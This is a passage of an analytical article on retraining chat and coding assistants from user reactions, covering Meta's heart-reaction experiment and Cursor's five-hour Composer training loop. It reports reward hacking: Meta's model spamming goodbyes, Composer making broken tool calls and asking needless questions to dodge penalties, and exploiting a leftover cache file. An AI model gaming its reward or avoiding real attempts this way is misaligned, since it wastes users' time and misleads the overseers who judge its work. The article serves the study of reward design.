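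Training used best-of-N sampling with four responses to each prompt, and each update made the highest-scoring response more likely. A penalty helped keep the model close to its starting version. Each version was trained for about 10,000 steps of 128 examples, or 1.28 million examples. This took one to two days on 256 Nvidia H100 chips, so a company with that hardware could change its assistant's personality that quickly.

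Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts. The table combines the results of this live test with offline scores. The counts per million replies are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Replies containing "bye", per million | 7,200 | 20,000 | 28,000 |
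| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The percentages obscure how much more goodbyes increased than hearts. Per million replies, the aggressive version received 280 more hearts than the baseline and produced 20,800 more messages containing "bye", or about 74 such messages for every extra heart.

The evidence that hearts increased is strong for the aggressive version, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 187 to 374 extra hearts per million messages. For the moderate version, the interval is 7 to 187, so the true gain could be close to zero. Both intervals are probably too narrow because the calculation treats every message as independent, even though one enthusiastic user can give many hearts.

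Han and colleagues describe the changes in helpfulness as falls of 4 and 16 percent. These percentages are hard to interpret because the score has no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score would leave the ranking unchanged but make the falls look tiny. The gaps between scores mean more. Reward models of this type learn from pairs of responses, using the formula

chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

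where a and b are the two scores. If the published scores are on that scale, a gap of 0.25 means that the baseline's reply would win about 56 percent of the time against the aggressive version's. A gap of 0.07 means it would win about 52 percent of the time against the moderate version's. So the average loss was modest, which is what one would expect if most replies were still about as useful as before.

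Most visibly, replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, although their length barely changed. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. Anthropic later found above-average sycophancy in Claude's conversations about relationships, so a developer would want to check at least relationship support for flattery.

### Why the model learned to say goodbye

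People often use a heart to close a conversation. In Meta's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. The reward model learned this pattern, and the chat model picked it up in training.

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives a simple way to describe the problem. A positive reaction requires a user to like the reply and also to do something about it, so

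chance of a heart = chance of liking the reply × chance of reacting if they like it

Suppose 80 percent of users like a helpful answer in the middle of a conversation and 80 percent like a friendly farewell at the end. If one in 1,000 satisfied users gives a heart in the middle and two in 1,000 give one at the end, the farewell gets twice as many hearts even though users like both replies equally. A reward model trained on the hearts alone cannot separate how much users like a reply from how likely they are to react at that point in the conversation.

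Some of the replies were absurd goodbyes. When one user greeted the assistant, the reply that scored highly for hearts was that it had been nice chatting and to have a wonderful day. In another conversation, the user typed gibberish and the aggressive version repeatedly said goodbye.

In another example, a user said their day was going badly. The baseline reply expressed sympathy and ended by asking what was on their mind. The reply with the higher predicted chance of a heart left out that question and offered a list of resources. Both versions trained on hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, which could matter more than an extra "bye" to someone who wants to talk.

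The goodbyes probably account for little of the gain in hearts. If a message containing "bye" gets two hearts per 1,000 instead of one, 20,800 more of them would bring in only about 21 of the 280 extra hearts the aggressive version gained. Most of the rest presumably came from the warmer tone, or from friendly closings that did not use the word. Removing "bye" from the model's vocabulary would therefore have hidden the most obvious sign of the change but left most of the change itself.

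Shorter conversations could also have raised the heart rate without pleasing users more. Meta counted hearts per message, so the rate rises if people give the same number of hearts over fewer messages. A 22 percent fall in messages would produce the whole 28 percent increase. There is no evidence that conversations shrank nearly that much, but Han and colleagues did not report conversation length, and a model that keeps saying goodbye might well shorten conversations.

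A different Meta team later found the same habit with thumbs-up reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team found that users typically gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and pleasantries are common, and compared the result to ChatGPT's sycophancy problem. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to the clarifying questions before it, so a model trained to predict those clicks scored long answers higher than questions. This might also explain why the assistant Meta trained on heart reactions asked fewer questions.

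### Which version would hearts have chosen?

If Meta had picked a version by hearts alone, it would have picked the aggressive one. The gain in hearts was large and highly statistically significant, and the heart count would not have revealed the goodbyes. OpenAI's A/B test of HH had the same weakness because it also measured reactions that the training had rewarded. Meta's researchers found the problem by reading the replies and then counting a word that kept appearing.

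The researchers preferred the moderate version, which they considered a healthy balance, and reported no visible reward hacking in it. They never saw it repeat goodbyes in message after message, but its use of "bye" had nearly tripled, it asked half as many follow-up questions, and its safety violations rose as much as the aggressive version's. It looks like an earlier stage of the same drift, and someone who had not seen the aggressive version might not have known what to look for.

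*SAGE* (2026), a system for improving a chatbot's instructions, takes a better approach by checking for safety and sycophancy before it chooses a winner. It tests several new sets of instructions on real users for about 48 hours, excludes any that do worse on offline tests of either problem, and favors whichever remaining set brings the most people back the next day. A strict rule of this kind might have excluded both of Meta's hearts-trained versions, because safety violations rose by more than a percentage point in each. Meta did not publish error margins for those figures, so it's unclear whether the rise was more than noise.

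### An accurate predictor of the wrong thing

Han and colleagues also proposed using the hearts predictor to check models before release. They used it to score ten earlier models' replies to 10,000 fixed prompts, then compared the average scores with the changes in the rate of heart reactions that Meta had seen when it tested those models on users. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match. The exact figure is uncertain with only ten models, but a correlation that strong is unlikely to be due to chance.

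The predictor's forecasts of how many hearts a model will get are impressive, but they are very little help in judging whether the model is any good. Han and colleagues found that the predictor was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone or style. An assistant that gave wrong answers in a cheerful tone could pass a check based on hearts, while a more honest one could fail because users liked its answers less. The paper does recommend combining the check with separate tests of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

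Meta had also not trained any of the ten models directly for hearts, so a high score meant that a model happened to write the kind of reply that users reward. A future model trained to raise the score can learn to write replies that raise it more than they raise actual hearts. In Meta's experiment, the predictor still ranked the three versions correctly. Its average score rose by 18 percent for the moderate version and 33 percent for the aggressive one, while actual hearts rose by 9.7 and 28 percent.

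Harder training can raise a chat model's reward-model scores without raising engagement. Nie and colleagues' twelfth version beat its predecessor in 70.7 percent of comparisons scored by a reward model trained on user traffic, compared with the usual 50 to 65 percent. When Meta released it to users, one measure of engagement was flat and the other fell by 2.9 percent. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, had scored the new version higher only 43.7 percent of the time, which in hindsight was a warning. The team decided to treat win rates above 65 percent as a sign of trouble.

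### How safe is a small weight?

Han and colleagues think developers can use hearts safely if they keep the weight on them modest and balance it against other goals. In their experience, hearts mostly rose together with helpfulness but tended to conflict with safety. They found a version they liked just by trying several weights and inspecting the results. This is a reasonable case for using hearts to adjust an assistant's tone, and their experiment shows that a lower weight reduced the damage to helpfulness.

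Nie and colleagues were more cautious. They judged models of user reactions unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning and used them only as additional scores when choosing which responses to train on. The two teams may disagree less than this suggests, because Han's team also trained on the best of several responses and penalized the model for changing too much, which made the process fairly gentle. But Han's team had the model produce new responses as it changed and kept rewarding those with a high predicted chance of a heart, which gives a bad habit more chances to grow.

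Han and colleagues suggest a further safeguard, which they did not test. Developers could count the hearts score only when a reply is already helpful enough, instead of always adding it to the other scores. A warm goodbye would then earn credit when the user was leaving, but not when they had just said hello. This should prevent most pointless goodbyes, since they would score low on a decent measure of helpfulness.

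A helpfulness threshold might be less effective against flattery, because the people or models that judge helpfulness can rate flattering replies highly too. In their study of Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses. It sometimes preferred the response with more potential to distort a user's beliefs or take over their decisions. A flattering reply could therefore pass the threshold and also receive heart reactions.

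Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, so it is unknown whether Meta's training increased flattery. They measured tone, and a cheerful reply can still tell a user that their plan is bad. The closest evidence comes from *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026), which used simulated users to compare ten ways of rewarding a mental health chatbot called Ash. Rewarding only replies that users would agree with produced 95 percent of the gain in predicted retention that came from rewarding a mix of 26 signals, but the simulated users wrote shorter messages and showed less insight into their problems.

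The exact figure of 95 percent deserves little weight, because Zhu and colleagues warn that their retention model can rank versions but not measure how much they differ. Still, the result suggests that a developer who tracked only retention might not notice that a chatbot had become sycophantic. Zhu and colleagues released only a version trained on the mix, because they thought the narrower rewards could harm vulnerable people. In a three-week test with about 6,700 users in each group, this version raised the share of users who returned after a week by 2.6 percentage points, and users expressed more insight and more appreciation.

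Han and colleagues report no comparable result for Meta's three versions. They do not say how long the live test lasted or whether more people came back, and they acknowledge that habits like the goodbyes may please users briefly but reduce long-term engagement. Their figures give little reason to expect the extra hearts to help much. The aggressive version raised the heart rate by 0.028 percentage points. If hearts cause people to stay, and if the earlier ten-point comparison also counted hearts per message, that increase would improve a new user's odds of staying by about 0.02 percent.

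## Cursor's coding assistant, retrained on user behavior every few hours

Meta took a day or two to train each version of its assistant on predicted hearts. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, shortened the whole cycle of collecting reactions, training, testing and release to hours. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company could release a new checkpoint of its coding model, Composer, as often as every five hours. Composer twice learned to avoid bad scores without doing better work, and Cursor corrected its training both times. The company argues that such tricks are hard to hide from real users. This is fairly convincing for code that visibly fails, but much less so for faults that users enjoy.

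Cursor's "real-time" reinforcement learning is a very fast form of batch retraining, because the company tests each checkpoint before release. At the maximum rate, users would get more than 30 new versions a week, whereas OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in a year.

### One five-hour cycle

At the start of each cycle, software in the editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint's work. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from these interactions and turns the responses into reward signals. It then adjusts all the model's weights and runs the new checkpoint through its test suites. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the checkpoint and starts collecting data on it.

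Cursor has not published the full reward. *Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz, April 2026) describes two ways the company judges changes to the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. The first is to measure the share of the assistant's code that remains in the user's files after fixed intervals. The second is to have a language model read the user's next message. Moving on to another feature is a good sign, and pasting in an error report is a bad one. The training reward may use similar measures.

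Cursor trains Composer mainly in simulated coding sessions, but Jackson and colleagues say it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, said that a model can sometimes detect that its environment is fake and will try tricks there to get a better reward. Training on real sessions avoids both problems.

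The test suites include CursorBench, whose tasks come from Cursor engineers' own work. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median task requires changing 181 lines of code but is described in only 390 characters, so the model has to work out much of what the user wants. Separate tests cover ambiguous requests, code quality, and whether the model leaves code alone when the user has only asked a question.

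Frequent releases could make a slow decline easy to miss. If each checkpoint scored 0.2 points lower than the one before, no single comparison would look alarming, but the total drop would reach almost 7 points after a week of releases every five hours. Comparing each checkpoint with a fixed older version would reveal the decline, but Cursor does not say whether it does this.

### Tab and the need for fresh data

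Cursor first used this method on Tab, its autocomplete model, which suggests the user's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain wrote in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

They wanted Tab to stay quiet when a suggestion was unlikely to help. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected score for making a suggestion is

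0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25 percent, so a model trained on this reward learns to make a suggestion only above that level. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on possible jumps to other parts of the code.

The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected fewer. For example, if they had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79 and reject 49 instead of 70.

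Tab's training uses a policy gradient, a standard method in reinforcement learning:

direction of update = average of (R × ∇ log p)

Here R is the reward for an action, p is the probability the model gave that action, and ∇ log p is the direction to move the weights to make the action more likely. The formula requires on-policy data, meaning data from the model being updated. After an update, the old data come from a slightly different model.

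Suppose a coding assistant asks a clarifying question in 2 percent of its replies, nearly always when the request is vague, and users respond well. Training then raises the rate to 20 percent, and the assistant starts questioning people whose requests were clear. Their irritated responses are almost absent from the old data but would appear in data from the new checkpoint, so further training on the old data could raise the rate even more. Composer's five-hour cycle keeps the data entirely or almost entirely on-policy, though the signal is noisy and Cursor still needs large batches to see progress.

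### Broken tool calls

Composer does much of its work through tool calls, which are commands to do things like read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid call, so a broken call could never earn a bad score. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

For example, with invented scores of 1 for a success and −1 for a failure, a real attempt has an expected score of −0.6 if Composer has a 20 percent chance of success. A broken call gets no score, which has the same effect in training as a score of 0. Training on the failures makes real attempts at such tasks less likely. Because the probabilities of all the model's options must add up to one, broken calls can become more likely even though they are never rewarded.

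Cursor fixed the problem by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples. It does not say how it noticed the problem. Users may have seen the assistant get stuck, since Heule and Katz note that a failed call can block it or send it badly off course. They also describe automatic alerts for unusual numbers of tool errors, which could reveal this kind of problem without any user complaints.

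### Questions in place of edits

Composer also learned a subtler trick, putting off risky edits by asking for clarification. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so a bad edit could lower its score, but a question contained no code to penalize.

Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward, which the company does not explain, the incentive never shifted back toward editing, however often Composer asked questions. Without intervention, the share of replies with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and modified the reward to stabilize the editing rate.

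In both cases, Composer could avoid a negative score by not making a real attempt. Cursor had deliberately given Tab the same option. Users lose little when autocomplete suggests nothing, but a needless question wastes the time of someone who has asked for a change. Meta's training on hearts had the opposite side effect, roughly halving the number of follow-up questions. A reward can evidently make an assistant ask more or fewer questions without anyone intending it.

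### What the trial of Composer 1.5 showed

Cursor also ran an A/B test of Composer 1.5 among people using Auto, a setting that chooses a model for them. Jackson and colleagues reported that the assistant's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and latency fell by 10.3 percent.

The company reported these figures itself, and its post does not include sample sizes, error margins, starting rates or the number of training cycles involved. If the figures are relative changes, as seems likely, the improvements in quality were small. For example, if 80 percent of edits had stayed in users' code before, about 82 percent would have stayed afterward.

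A model could improve the first figure just by avoiding difficult edits. Suppose users keep 95 percent of the edits for 60 easy requests and 60 percent of the edits for 40 hard ones, for a total of 81 out of 100. If the model asks a question instead of attempting eight of the hard requests, users keep about 76 edits out of 92. The share rises from 81 to 82.8 percent, close to the gain Cursor reported, even though users get fewer useful edits. Latency might fall too, because a question usually takes less time to write than an edit.

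There is no evidence that this explains Cursor's results, and the fall in dissatisfied messages is some evidence against it, since needless questions would probably annoy people. But the example shows why Cursor also needs to track how often Composer makes any edits.

### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live use, because a model can exploit any flaw in how the company collects reactions and converts them into scores. But they argue that it is also harder to get away with, because people who need working code will object, whereas in a simulation a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Each attempted hack then becomes a "bug report" that Cursor can use to improve the training.

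They add that a higher score means a better model if "our reward truly captures what users want". But a reward that captured this perfectly could not be hacked. Both of Composer's tricks were possible because the reward left out something that mattered to users. When that happens, users can expose the problem only if their displeasure reaches the company some other way, such as through complaints. Cursor credits its monitoring with catching the change in clarifying questions, so it must have been tracking something that showed the change.

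Problem behavior is also easier to detect in simulations than the argument suggests. While training Composer 2, Cursor noticed that the model had started leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, or using only the terminal. The company sometimes added new rewards to correct such habits. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes more elaborate cases from synthetic tasks. In one, the model found a leftover cache file and used it to work out how a deleted function had been defined. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a third-party API. Automated monitoring tools, not users, helped Cursor find these workarounds.

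Still, programmers are better placed than many users to notice bad work, because they can run the code and see whether it crashes. The simulated customers in Williams and colleagues' booking experiment could not check their bookings, so they rewarded ones that did not exist.

Other coding faults take longer to appear. A security hole may cause no visible trouble for months, and until then the code stays in place and looks like a success. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If a bug took a week to surface, Cursor could have released more than 30 more checkpoints by then, all trained without information about the bug.

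The argument is weakest when users like the fault. People in OpenAI's trial preferred the flattering GPT-4o candidate, and Meta's users rewarded the "bye" habit with hearts. A coding assistant that praised a poor design, or confidently said a half-finished job was done, might also get fewer dissatisfied replies at first. Cursor has not reported either problem in Composer, but the tests it describes do not specifically check for flattery or false claims of success.

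### Reports since March 2026

Cursor has published little about the five-hour loop since then. Its post on Composer 2.5 does not mention the loop but describes a more precise way to correct mistakes such as bad tool calls. One error among hundreds of calls barely affects the score for a whole session. Cursor therefore inserts a short hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the point of the error and trains on it much as OpenClaw-RL trains on hints drawn from users' corrections.

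SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026. By then, Cursor and SpaceXAI had trained Grok 4.5 on data that included trillions of tokens from real developers' sessions with coding assistants. User behavior therefore remained part of the training data, but neither Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* nor its *Introducing Grok 4.7* mentions live retraining. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that Cursor became Grok Build at the end of November. It is unclear whether the live retraining continues.

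Longer tasks may have made such a fast loop less practical. Grok 4.7's reinforcement learning focused on problems that take many hours, and a five-hour cycle cannot include the result of a ten-hour job started within it. Jackson and colleagues had expected this change and predicted that feedback would become less frequent but clearer, because users would judge finished work instead of single edits.

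*Position* (2026), a paper from outside Cursor on reinforcement learning after deployment, argues that deployed systems should keep learning because conditions keep changing. It gives coding assistants' acceptance rates as an example of a signal they already receive. Composer's two tricks suggest that developers who train systems this way will also need to keep checking what the signal leaves out.

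A slower alternative is to use reactions to decide what to train on, without turning them directly into rewards. In a 2026 talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair, a speaker named Robinson described a system in which developers use user feedback and A/B tests to design new evaluations and harder training problems, and the model then trains on those problems. This gives developers a chance to reject a preference for flattery before they build it into a task, but users wait longer for improvements.
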